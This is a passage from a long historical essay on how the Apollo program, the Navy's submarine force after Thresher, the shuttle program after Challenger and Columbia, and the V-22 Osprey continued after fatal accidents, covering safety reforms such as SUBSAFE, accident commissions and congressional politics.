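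The first of NASA's two uncrewed Saturn V flights during the stand-down was almost perfect, but the second lost two engines on the way up, and its third stage failed to restart in orbit. Apollo 7 then spent eleven days in Earth orbit testing the redesigned command module.

The next flight was meant to test the command module and the lunar module together near Earth. By August 1968 it was clear that the lunar module would not be ready in time, and Low proposed flying to the Moon in December without it. His main reason was the schedule, since waiting for the lunar module would have pushed later flights into the following year. American intelligence also thought that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon. In September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, flew around it and returned to Earth.

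NASA waited for Apollo 7 to succeed before announcing the change in November. Apollo 8 took off on 21 December 1968 and circled the Moon ten times. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, which had failed in several ways on its previous flight. The mission's commander, Frank Borman, had served on the board that investigated the fire.

There was a sensible engineering case for Apollo 8. In 1967 Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, warned against attempting a landing on the first flight to leave Earth's gravity, because NASA had much to learn about navigation, communications and temperature control on the way. Apollo 8 provided that experience without a landing. But it was also a large new risk, taken less than two years after NASA had lost a crew. The deadline that helped Apollo recover from the fire also gave managers a reason to take such risks, and without it NASA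 would probably have moved more slowly.

Two more test flights followed, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, a little over five months before the end of the decade. At the start of 1968 NASA had said it could still meet the goal if it landed within the first nine Saturn V flights, and Apollo 11 was the sixth.

### Was it the deadline or the money?

A rival explanation for Apollo's recovery is that by 1967 it was too late to stop the program. Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, reconstructed Apollo's spending from budget documents in *A new accounting for Apollo*, the source of the amounts and shares below. These figures count money when NASA committed it and are not adjusted for inflation. Fiscal years then ran from July to June.

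| Fiscal year | Committed to Apollo | Share of final total committed by year's end | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | 50% | Phillips reviews North American |
| 1967 | $3.38 billion | 63% | Fire |
| 1968 | $3.01 billion | 75% | Uncrewed tests |
| 1969 | $2.45 billion | 84% | Apollo 7 to 10 |
| 1970 | $1.93 billion | 92% | First two landings; Apollo 13 accident; one landing cancelled |
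| 1971 | $1.11 billion | 96% | Two more landings cancelled; Apollo 14 |
| 1972 | $0.78 billion | 99% | Apollo 15 and 16 |
| 1973 | $0.18 billion | 100% | Apollo 17 |

By June 1967 NASA had committed about $16 billion, roughly three-quarters of what it would commit before the month of the first landing. Cancelling then would have saved more than $9 billion, but the country would have had little to show for the money already committed. The hardware was also well advanced. Apollo Explorer attributes much of Apollo's chance of recovery to North American already building Block II, an improved command module that corrected many of the faults of the one that burned. If the fire had happened in 1963, before any of this existed, the program might have had a much harder time.

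In 1967 Apollo had both a promise to keep and a large investment, while Apollo Applications had neither, so comparing the two programs can't show whether the promise or the investment mattered. The period after 1969 is more useful because the United States had by then kept its promise and still had most of the hardware.

NASA had ordered 15 Saturn V rockets and planned ten landing missions, Apollo 11 to Apollo 20. In January 1970 it cancelled Apollo 20, partly to free its rocket for the Skylab space station, since Webb had decided in 1968 not to order more. In April an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew barely got home. The accident did not end the program, even though Apollo had already met its goal. NASA fixed the design and flew again nine months later. But in September 1970, before flights resumed, it cancelled two more landings to save money, and two Saturn Vs never flew.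 NASA had already paid for most of what those landings needed, which suggests that hardware and past spending were not enough to protect Apollo.

The falling budget is weaker evidence than it looks. Apollo's funding peaked around the time of the fire and dropped every year afterwards, but the Planetary Society notes that spending on a large project normally peaks before the project achieves anything, because designing and building cost more than operating. This pattern probably explains most of the decline before 1969, but it doesn't explain the cancelled landings as well. The Apollo 13 accident may have made them easier to cancel, and the Vietnam War and a new president with other priorities certainly did. The end of the race was therefore at most one cause among several, though it did leave supporters of the later flights without the argument that had worked in 1967.

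Congress also seems to have cared more about the landing than about the date. The Senate committee wrote that missing the end of the decade would be regrettable, but it defended the target mainly because a program without a schedule would take more time and money. It did not blame NASA for delays, and it wanted safety to come first even if that meant missing the date. Brooke and Percy added that a landing in the early 1970s "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". NASA had good reason to believe that it could miss the deadline and keep the program, but it could not easily have given up on the Moon while the Soviets were still trying to get there.

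The last Moon landing, Apollo 17, was in December 1972. In its budget proposal the following year, NASA said that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no more money for it. Apollo spacecraft flew four more times. Three took crews to Skylab in 1973, and the last docked with a Soviet Soyuz in July 1975.

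## Safety reform as the price of resuming: USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA kept its program by agreeing to change it. Many programs recover in a similar way, continuing because the people who run them accept binding new rules. The agency usually gets permission to resume within a year or two, but the public gets the safety it was promised only if the agency still follows the rules decades later, when few outsiders are checking.

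After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the U.S. Navy accepted safety reforms as a condition of resuming work, and it has mostly kept them. NASA did the same after Challenger, but much of its reform had lapsed by Columbia's last mission.

### The loss of Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class of nuclear submarines that the Navy built to hunt Soviet submarines. It could dive to about 1,300 feet, while the Navy had designed its other postwar submarines for 700, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. On 10 April 1963, after nine months of work at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, its crew began a test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod. They told the rescue ship above that they had "minor difficulties" and were trying to rise by forcing seawater out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Minutes later the hull collapsed, killing all 129 people aboard.

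The Navy has never established the exact cause of Thresher's loss. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. About 3,000 of the submarine's silver-brazed pipe joints were exposed to full sea pressure. One or more of them probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could then surface only by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. The air cooled as it rushed through narrow fittings, and moisture in it froze and choked the flow.

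The Navy's court of inquiry had reproduced this last failure at a pier on a sister ship, Tinosa. Ice formed on strainers that were not in the system's design but had been added to keep dirt out of the valves. Until then the Navy had tested these systems only for a few seconds at a time, at shallow depth.

During Thresher's repairs, the shipyard tested 145 of the old joints with a new ultrasonic method and found 14 percent substandard. It stopped there because more testing would have delayed the submarine. Several senior officers reasoned that a joint that had survived more than 40 trips to full depth must be sound, although joints on other submarines had failed after passing their pressure tests.

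The court thought flooding had "in all probability" come first. Bruce Rule, an acoustic analyst who testified before the court, disagrees. On NavSource, he writes that an electrical failure stopped the pumps that cooled the reactor, the reactor shut down, and the submarine sank without flooding first. The rescue ship's crew heard compressed air and then the collapse of the hull, but not the noise of major flooding. The court issued its report a year before anyone photographed the wreck. In *Declassify the Thresher Data*, Bryant (2018) also doubts that burst piping was the underlying cause. Bryant, a retired submarine captain, belongs to a volunteer team that sued for the records. The team says the records are missing a chart that Rule used to brief the court. A Navy spokesperson told WMDT, a local broadcaster, that the Navy stood by the court's conclusions.

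The evidence now available probably can't settle the order of events. Both accounts include a reactor shutdown and a frozen ballast system, so in either case the crew had no working backup once they lost propulsion.

Uncertainty about why Thresher sank may have improved the reform. In *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, Callaghan (1987) argues that because the Navy could not name one cause, it had to review design, construction, operation and overhaul together, and found faults that a narrower inquiry might have missed. This suggests that a program can recover without first identifying a clear, fixable cause.

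### Why the Navy kept building

The Navy went on building submarines while it investigated the loss of Thresher. The risk of nuclear war had already led it to concentrate on submarines that carried ballistic missiles, according to a U.S. Navy account of a talk by Joe Yurso, the watch officer at the Portsmouth yard when Thresher sank. These submarines could hide at sea and strike back after an attack on the United States, and by 1967 the Navy had 41 of them. Thresher did not carry ballistic missiles, but some of the same yards built both kinds, so a general halt would also have delayed the missile submarines.

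The attack submarines had their own strategic justification. Callaghan describes a Soviet submarine fleet that had been growing since the late 1950s, and Thresher was the first of the boats the Navy meant to send against it. The court of inquiry also reaffirmed its confidence in the basic design, so the Navy did not need a new one.

The depth limit also let the Navy reduce the danger without halting submarine operations. Each submarine was restricted in depth and maneuvers until inspectors had independently recertified it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Unlike a spacecraft that can't reach orbit, a submarine limited to shallower depths is still useful. The limit also let the Navy enforce the reforms one boat at a time, since each boat needed the certificate to return to full depth.

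### What SUBSAFE requires

The Navy created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) in June 1963, less than two months after the accident, and issued its formal certification standard that December. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep the sea out and ensure that a submarine can surface if water gets in. It covers the hull, the control surfaces that steer the boat up and down, and the seawater, hydraulic and high-pressure air systems. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy also installed an emergency blow system, which sends air from the storage tanks to the ballast tanks by a shorter path with as few restrictions as possible.

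The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside this boundary. It accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld forms, test results and signed statements by the workers who did the job. If the record is missing, Sullivan testified, the Navy cannot certify the work, however good it was. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine, and NAVSEA says they can include the quarry a metal came from. Thresher's records were so poor that the court struggled to work out which joints the shipyard had pressure-tested.

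Certification continues after a submarine enters service. Anyone who opens a certified system has to document the work and sign for it, and crews and shipyards inspect critical equipment on a fixed schedule. Auditors check a sample of the work on each new or overhauled submarine before it goes to sea. They also audit the organizations that do the work, including contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters.

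Under SUBSAFE, three separate offices share authority. A program manager handles cost and schedule, a technical office is responsible for the requirements, and a safety office audits compliance. When the manager presents a submarine for certification, the other two must attend and agree, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The manager must ask the technical office for any exception.

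### The record, and Scorpion

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. As of April 2023, NAVSEA reported that the Navy had lost only one since then and had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect because the earlier period includes the crude boats of the First World War, but the Navy has operated at great depth for decades without another loss like Thresher's.

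The one submarine lost after Thresher was Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had not been through SUBSAFE certification, but its loss doesn't show that certification works. Sullivan testified that it sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed, while NAVSEA calls the reasons unknown. According to the Naval Submarine League, Rule believes that the main battery exploded, and if he is right, Sullivan probably is too. The loss is better evidence of how slowly the Navy carried out the reform it had promised, since five years after Thresher it was still sending uncertified submarines to sea.

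### How NASA's reforms came apart

*Normalization of deviance* is Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused disaster. The officers who trusted Thresher's old joints reasoned in much this way, but Vaughan developed the idea from the O-rings that destroyed Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern in the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and fatally damaged Columbia's wing.

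The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings or foam to strike the orbiter, so each violated the specifications when it first happened. Engineers analyzed the first case of each and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. Later cases then looked normal, and every safe landing added to the evidence that flying was acceptable. When worse damage occurred, engineers expanded what they considered normal.

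In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Managers rated the problem lower than earlier cases and let the deadline for a fix slip until after Columbia's flight. When foam struck Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need" without telling them how. Engineers usually had to prove that the shuttle was safe to fly, but now they had to prove that it was unsafe, and they needed the pictures to do it.

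Everyone at NASA knew about both problems, as Vaughan points out in *System Effects*, so none of this required a cover-up. The people responsible for oversight depended on the project teams for information, so they also adopted the teams' view that the risk was small.

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programs it checked. NASA created an office in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority over the safety staff at the field centers, who still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and NASA did not change it. From 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor and gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. In 2002 another review found that NASA had no truly independent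 safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. This history helps explain why the Columbia board concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of Challenger.

Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing that conclusion, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so her work and the board's are not independent. But the reviews of 1990 and 2002, which came before the accident, do support the finding. Vaughan does not blame NASA alone, since the White House and Congress had set the budgets its managers were trying to meet.

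### What the Navy did differently

NASA staff had already begun studying the Navy's SUBSAFE program in August 2002, according to a progress report (NASA 2003). Forty NAVSEA staff were at Kennedy Space Center from 13 to 17 January 2003 for briefings on how NASA prepared and launched the shuttle, and Columbia launched from there on 16 January.

The Columbia board made the comparison in detail that summer.

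| | Navy submarines under SUBSAFE | The shuttle before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to safety requirements | Rare, and need approval from outside the program | Easier to get |
| Checks on compliance | A separate office verifies it | The shuttle program controlled both engineering and safety |
| Budget pressure | Relatively little | Managers had to juggle cost, schedule and safety |
| Past accidents | Regular training based on Thresher and Scorpion | Informal learning and a voluntary database |

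The board put most weight on authority. It wanted an independent technical office to own the shuttle's requirements and any waivers, because a manager with a launch date will always have reasons to grant a waiver. Independent funding matters for the same reason. NASA had made its safety staff separate on the organization chart but left them dependent on money from the programs they oversaw, and it cut safety staff when it had to reduce costs.

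The Navy also keeps teaching its staff about past accidents. In annual training, its submarine staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Navy's reactor program, which has never had a reactor accident, had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996. The board noted that NASA used none of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers. Andrew Chaikin, a space historian who now teaches NASA engineers about these accidents, writes in *The Next Accident* that awareness "has a shelf life."

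The board chose the Navy's programs because they had good records, so it could not tell whether other organizations had similar rules and failed anyway. The Navy also had an easier job in some respects. It operates many similar submarines over decades, while the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that NASA treated as a routine one. The Navy could also enforce its rules by limiting a submarine to shallow depths, while NASA could only cancel or delay a flight.

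But the terms for resuming also differed. According to the board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the recommendations NASA had to carry out before returning to flight largely addressed the physical cause, for example by preventing the loss of foam. An agency can meet such conditions once, whereas the Navy must earn SUBSAFE certification for every new submarine and again after every major overhaul.

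Even so, SUBSAFE weakened. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a review of the whole program, and in September 1985 it set up the independent safety office, 22 years after Thresher sank. The office's auditors found defects, a group of senior experts investigated, and the loss of Challenger added urgency. Sullivan reported that the reviews had found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. In 1963 the court of inquiry had made the same complaint about the managers at Portsmouth.

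This time the Navy found the problem without losing a submarine, largely because it was looking for problems. But Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that years of compulsory staff cuts had made him worry about whether the Navy could keep checking its submarines properly.

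## Accident commissions and the permission to resume

After a fatal accident, someone has to judge when the repairs are good enough. The Navy made this judgment for each submarine separately, when it certified the boat. For more public programs, governments often appoint an *accident commission*, a temporary body that explains the accident and recommends changes. The commission usually can't ground or restart a program, but an agency finds it hard to resume until the commission has reported and the agency has addressed most of its recommendations.

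An inquiry can help a program recover by shifting attention from whether the work should continue to what needs fixing. The investigation also takes months, during which public anger may fade. Once the recommendations are published, a president or senator who wants to support the program can point to those that have been completed, which is easier than promising that the next flight will be safe.

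Most of this works only if people trust the investigators. The inquiries into Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia differed considerably, most of all in how much control NASA kept.

### Who investigated NASA

On the night of the Apollo 1 fire, James Webb told his colleagues that this was "an event that we have to control". Logsdon, in *Return to Flight*, writes that Webb went to President Johnson the next day and admitted that many people wanted a presidential commission. Webb argued that NASA was the best organization to investigate, and Johnson agreed. NASA had already picked the first members of what became the Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the mission's official number. Floyd Thompson, who ran NASA's Langley research center, chaired the board, which reported in about ten weeks.

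The board was frank about the spacecraft and the careless work on it. But NASA's earlier doubts about the contractor came out only when a senator, tipped off by a reporter, exposed them, so keeping the inquiry inside the agency did not prevent public embarrassment.

In 1986 NASA had no leader like Webb. Its administrator, James Beggs, was on leave to fight a federal indictment, which the government later dropped with an apology. William Graham, the acting head, had become Beggs's deputy a few weeks earlier over the objections of Beggs and other senior staff. Graham's staff briefed him on how Webb had handled the fire, but according to Logsdon he apparently never argued for keeping the inquiry inside NASA. He and the White House settled on an outside commission in a series of phone calls that night. Reagan announced the commission on 3 February. It had 13 members, with William Rogers as chairman,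 and 120 days to find the cause and recommend corrective action.

Within days of the Challenger explosion, NASA's engineers had traced it to a joint in the right booster. On 14 February, in a closed meeting at Kennedy Space Center, the commission learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold. Thiokol's managers had overruled them, apparently at the urging of NASA officials, and the senior NASA managers who approved the launch had not known about the disagreement. The commission then barred anyone involved in the launch decision from helping with the inquiry, widened its investigation to NASA's management, and announced that the agency's decision-making "may have been flawed".

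The Rogers Commission reported on 6 June 1986, after interviewing more than 160 people. Its nine recommendations included a new or redesigned booster joint, outside engineers to oversee the redesign, a review of every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and a flight rate that NASA had the resources to sustain. The commission ended by urging the administration and the nation to keep supporting NASA.

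The Columbia inquiry began closer to NASA. Administrator Sean O'Keefe set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board on the day of the accident, under a plan NASA had adopted after Challenger. Most of the first members were military and transport safety officials whom the plan listed by job title. NASA wrote the board's charter and supplied much of its early staff. After members of Congress complained that such a board could not be independent, O'Keefe rewrote the charter and appointed more members, including Logsdon himself and the former astronaut Sally Ride, who had served on the Rogers Commission.

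The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went further than the Rogers Commission had. It blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam, and it told the White House and Congress to recognize that their own decisions had contributed to the accident.

| | Apollo 1 (1967) | Challenger (1986) | Columbia (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the inquiry | NASA | The president | NASA |
| Who led it | Head of a NASA center | Former secretary of state | Retired admiral |
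| Time to report | About 10 weeks | 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| Main subject beyond the hardware | Workmanship and test safety | The decision to launch | NASA's culture, and budgets set by politicians |
| Outside check on the repairs | Congressional hearings | Expert panels | Expert panel |

The Columbia case suggests that who appoints an inquiry matters less than whether outsiders can force changes to it while it is running.

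### Feynman's dissent

Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist on the Rogers Commission, wanted its report to criticize NASA's overall performance much more harshly, but the other members toned this down. In his own separate findings, he wrote that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle's eventual record was much closer to the engineers' figure.

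The commission published Feynman's paper as an appendix, in a volume that came out well after the main report. Reporters and members of Congress therefore judged the commission mostly by the main report, which was milder.

Feynman also objected to the closing appeal. By his later account, Rogers first proposed it as a tenth recommendation, and Feynman pointed out that the commission had never discussed whether the country should go on supporting NASA. They compromised by calling it a "concluding thought". Feynman was right to object, since Reagan had asked for a cause and a remedy, and the members had gathered no evidence on whether the shuttle was worth its risks. Yet a reader could easily take their appeal as a considered answer to that question.

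### What independence cost

In March 1986, NASA expected to fly again by July 1987. James Kingsbury, the first head of the booster redesign, told the New York Times that the new boosters could be ready in 12 months. He planned to modify existing hardware, and NASA hoped to use 72 steel casings it had ordered six months before the accident. These casings allowed an improved joint that engineers had suggested as early as 1981.

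Members of the Rogers Commission thought NASA was moving too fast. On 7 May a Florida newspaper reported that some of them wanted independent experts to approve the new joint. Two days later NASA replaced Kingsbury, a change it had been considering for some time, and promised an outside panel. The National Research Council, which organizes expert advice for the US government, appointed 11 people to it under Guyford Stever, a former science adviser to President Ford.

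The Stever panel had no formal power over the launch date, but NASA could hardly launch against its objections. In October 1986 the panel wrote that NASA would probably have chosen a more basic alternative if it had not wanted to use the casings it had already ordered. The panel also asked for many more tests. After some internal argument, NASA added them and built a second stand for firing full-size boosters.

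The panel also saved NASA time. The Rogers Commission had suggested testing the boosters upright, which would have required a new $20 million stand and delayed the next flight by at least a year. NASA and Thiokol wanted to test them horizontally, and the panel agreed that this could be appropriate.

In the summer of 1986, NASA moved its expected launch date to early 1988, then later to June 1988, and then to August or September. Logsdon thinks NASA might have met its original date if left alone, but that accepting outside oversight ended any real chance of flying before 1988.

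The last delay had a different cause. To save time, NASA had ordered boosters for the next flight before the main tests of the new design. In December 1987 a redesigned ring near one test booster's nozzle failed. Without waiting to find out whether the design was bad or the test was too harsh, NASA went back to a version that had worked in August. Refitting the flight boosters took almost three months. The delay may well have been worthwhile, since NASA would otherwise have found out about the ring in flight.

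The panel's most controversial request was for a test with the worst flaw engineers could plausibly expect. Engineers used a putty knife, shoelaces and other tools to make holes in the main seals so that hot gas would reach the backups. Most people at NASA who joined the debate opposed the test. It cost $20 million, and a failure would have kept NASA from launching the next month, even though flight boosters were unlikely to have such flaws. Richard Truly, a former astronaut who was running the shuttle program, approved it anyway. In the test, on 18 August 1988, the backup seals held.

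Three weeks later the Stever panel wrote that "risks remain" and that NASA was responsible for judging whether they were acceptable, but that the panel had "no basis for objection" to the launch schedule. This is about as much permission as an outside body can honestly give.

Independent review was much less of a burden to NASA outside the booster. Engineers re-examined the whole shuttle and raised their count of parts whose failure could destroy it from 617 to 1,568. A second expert committee, under the retired general Alton Slay, complained that NASA still judged risks by experience and made too little use of statistics, but it found no reason to delay the launch. NASA postponed most of the larger improvements until the shuttle was flying again. It did install the escape system that Rogers had asked for, a pole that let the crew slide clear of the wing and parachute down. The pole worked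 only in a controlled glide below 20,000 feet, so it could not have saved Challenger's crew.

In 1967 and 1968 nobody could make such demands. After one round of congressional hearings, NASA made its repairs without outside supervision and planned Apollo 8 in secret. Some astronauts remembered this in 1986 and complained that the Apollo capsule had needed only 18 months. The comparison is a little unfair because Apollo had a deadline as well as no panel, and either could explain the speed.

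After Columbia, NASA again had an outside group check its work. Former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey led the group; Covey had piloted the 1988 return to flight. In June 2005 the group concluded that NASA had not fully met three of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. NASA launched the next month anyway, and a large piece of foam came off the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA did not fly again for a year.

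Outside scrutiny does not last either. Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006) write in *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* that the size of the Challenger investigations, together with NASA's reforms, led people to expect fewer accidents or none. The Rogers Commission disbanded after reporting, and the Stever panel finished its work when the shuttle was ready. By the time Columbia broke up, many of the reforms had lapsed, and Ride told fellow board members that she heard "echoes" of Challenger.

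### Do inquiries calm the public?

The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan has tested whether appointing an inquiry makes a problem go away, a tactic the British call kicking it into the long grass.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, compared 40 disasters, scandals and policy failures in Britain between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed public inquiries into 18 of them and refused or ignored calls for an inquiry into the other 22. He counted newspaper articles about each event over eight weeks. Coverage fell steeply in both groups, with no significant difference in how fast.

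His first analysis had seemed to show that inquiries reduced coverage. But ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in the first few weeks anyway. The difference disappeared once he compared events that had started with more similar coverage. This probably explains why so many people believe that inquiries make stories fade. They see a minister appoint one, usually within days, and then see coverage fall.

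With only 40 events, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also measured newspaper coverage rather than anger, and eight weeks is short compared with a 32-month stand-down. Still, the study weakens the idea that an inquiry helps a program by making people forget. In 1986 the inquiry probably kept the accident in people's minds for a while, since its hearings produced some of the most damaging news.

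An inquiry might instead change whom people blame. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, ran two online experiments with 474 British citizens. Participants read a made-up news story, based on a real 1980s case, about a dangerous drug that regulators had approved and then been slow to withdraw. In the first experiment, some participants also read that the health minister had appointed a judge to investigate. They blamed the minister as much as the others did.

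In the second experiment, everyone also read a verdict that either cleared the health department or criticized it. Some people read that it came from a judge's inquiry, and others that it came from a politician. The critical verdict led people to assign more responsibility, but it made no significant difference whether a judge or a politician had delivered it. People also rated how credible the verdict was, on a ten-point scale:

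| Source of the verdict | Cleared the department | Criticized the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

So the judge was more credible than a politician only when he criticized the government. Sulitzeanu-Kenan saw the same pattern in Lord Hutton's inquiry into the 2003 death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert. The press praised Hutton's independence until he reported largely in the government's favor, and then mocked him.

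The sample did not represent the British public. Most readers also thought the criticism was the more accurate account of this story, so they may have trusted the critical inquiry because it agreed with them. The experiment measured blame rather than whether people wanted the regulators' work to continue, which would be a closer comparison with a space program. But if the pattern holds more widely, a commission that cleared NASA in 1986 would have done it little good. The Rogers Commission condemned NASA's decisions before it asked the country to support the agency, and its criticism may be why people listened.

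### Why leaders appoint them anyway

Even if inquiries don't reduce coverage or blame, the wish to avoid blame appears to influence politicians' decisions to appoint them. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), another British study, compared events that led to inquiries with a random sample of the 620 that did not. It found that short-term blame avoidance, media coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, similarly argues that governments use expert commissions to manage blame, but hold back when giving experts authority looks too risky.

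Thomas and Cooper (2020), in *Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment*, suggest that an event attracts enough attention to prompt an inquiry when people can relate to the victims, the failings are visible and someone seems to deserve the blame. They offer this as an agenda for research, so it needs testing, but Challenger closely fits the description. The dead included a schoolteacher, and television showed the explosion.

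Reagan also risked less than a British minister usually does. In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiments, people blamed the drug agency most, the department above it less, and the minister least. NASA similarly stood between the president and the accident, so a commission that blamed NASA posed little threat to him.

The American evidence on what commissions achieve is more favorable. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama (2011) uses his own database, case studies and more than 200 interviews to argue that commissions often bring about real change, especially in a crisis, when politicians feel pressure to act but can't agree on what to do. In *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, he explains that a bipartisan panel can give everyone a single proposal to support, and that presidents can use one to gain power over their own agencies. More than two-thirds of the panels he studied reported unanimously,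 according to The Wilson Quarterly (2011). The Rogers Commission also stayed unanimous because Feynman agreed to sign the main report, with his objections in an appendix.

Tama and Sulitzeanu-Kenan can both be right, because they measured different things. An inquiry may have little effect on public opinion and still settle a dispute among officials. In 1986 the White House, Congress and NASA all accepted the Rogers Commission's recommendations within weeks. Reagan told NASA on 13 June to carry them out, and NASA replied on 14 July that it agreed with them. But Tama studied national security panels and whether governments adopted reforms, which a government can do in a program it would have continued anyway.

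### Had the leaders already decided?

Reagan promised more shuttle flights and more shuttle crews on the evening of the Challenger accident, six days before he announced the commission. By the middle of March his officials were comparing plans for recovery, all of which kept the shuttle. On 24 March, ten weeks before the Rogers Commission reported, Truly wrote a memo setting out his conditions for the next launch, including a daylight takeoff, a crew of NASA employees only and a landing in California. When he reread the memo in 1989, he found that NASA had done "almost precisely" what it laid out.

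The other two accidents look similar. Johnson let NASA investigate itself in 1967, which he probably would not have done if he had been considering ending Apollo. On the day Columbia broke up, Bush said that the journey into space would go on. None of the three inquiries initially had the task of deciding whether the program should continue.

The other cases also suggest that an outside commission is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to recover. The Navy investigated the loss of Thresher through its own court of inquiry and kept building submarines. President Carter appointed an outside commission under John Kemeny after Three Mile Island, but orders for new reactors did not recover.

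A defender of commissions could reply that early promises are easy to make. When Reagan made his, he did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected to the launch. If NASA had been investigating itself and a reporter had uncovered those objections months later, Congress might have been much less patient, and the president might have regretted his promise. NASA survived something similar in 1967, when Congress discovered the Phillips review, but at that time it had a Moon landing to finish. The shuttle program would probably have survived such a discovery too, because so many satellites were waiting for a launch, but this is impossible to know.

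Of the three cases, only the Columbia inquiry clearly affected how long the program lasted, because its board demanded recertification. Even so, the board supported flying again and left the end date to the president.

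## Contractors, districts and money already spent: the V-22 Osprey

The shuttle inquiries worked for presidents who already wanted NASA to recover, whereas Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel the V-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps transport aircraft, in 1989. He thought it cost too much, and no one had yet died in an Osprey. Congress kept paying for the program against his wishes, and it has since continued despite fatal crashes in each of the last four decades.

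People usually cite money to explain why the V-22 program survived its fatal accidents. Some think the contractors had spread the work across so many districts that Congress was unwilling to cancel it. Others think the government had spent too much to give up. The V-22's history supports one of these explanations much better than the other.

### Two ways money can protect a program

*Political engineering* began as Pentagon slang for spreading contracts over many districts. In *Defense Power Games* (1990), Chuck Spinney, a Defense Department analyst, described how it works together with front loading, in which officials start a program with a modest sum and play down what it will cost later. By the time the true cost becomes clear, voters in many districts depend on the money, and their representatives find it hard to vote for a cut.

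Spinney thought this favored complicated weapons. Their costs are hard to predict, which makes optimism easier, and they need more subcontractors, which gives officials more districts to choose from. He cited the V-22 and the B-2 bomber as production lines that were almost impossible to turn off. When members of Congress began organizing against the B-2 in July 1989, its manufacturer, Northrop, released figures showing that the work was spread over 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts.

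*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to continue with a failing course of action because much has already been spent on it. The psychologist Barry Staw showed it in a 1976 experiment where business students put more money into a disappointing investment if they had made the original choice themselves. Past spending is a bad reason to continue, because the money is gone either way. But finishing a half-built project can still make sense if the remaining work costs less than the alternatives.

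Political engineering depends on money that people still expect to receive, so it can influence a legislator who privately thinks the program is a waste. Escalation of commitment depends on money already spent, so it should most strongly affect the people who approved the spending. Cheney had not chosen the V-22 and had been in office for only a few weeks when he cancelled it.

### Cheney against Congress

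The Defense Department started the V-22 program in 1981. The Army led it at first but later lost interest, and the Marines became its main supporters because they needed to replace their aging CH-46 transport helicopters. In 1989 the department planned to build 657 production aircraft, 552 of them for the Marines, according to the Congressional Research Service report *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (Bolkcom, 2005).

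In April 1989 Cheney told a House committee that he couldn't justify the cost of an aircraft for "a very narrow mission" that helicopters could perform. He was looking for savings, and cancelling programs before production would save the most.

Congress restored the research money but put off a decision on production until an independent study had compared the V-22's cost and usefulness with those of other aircraft. In December, Cheney's deputy ordered the Navy, which managed the program, to stop spending on production anyway, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Is Told to Stop Work on Plane Congress Wants*.

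This began a long argument over whether the administration could refuse to spend money that Congress had provided. In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush held back $200 million, partly as a "contingency against incurring additional unnecessary sunk costs". Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that withholding the money was unauthorized. GAO (1991) explained that the law let a president delay spending for a few reasons, such as genuine savings, but not because he disagreed with Congress's policy.

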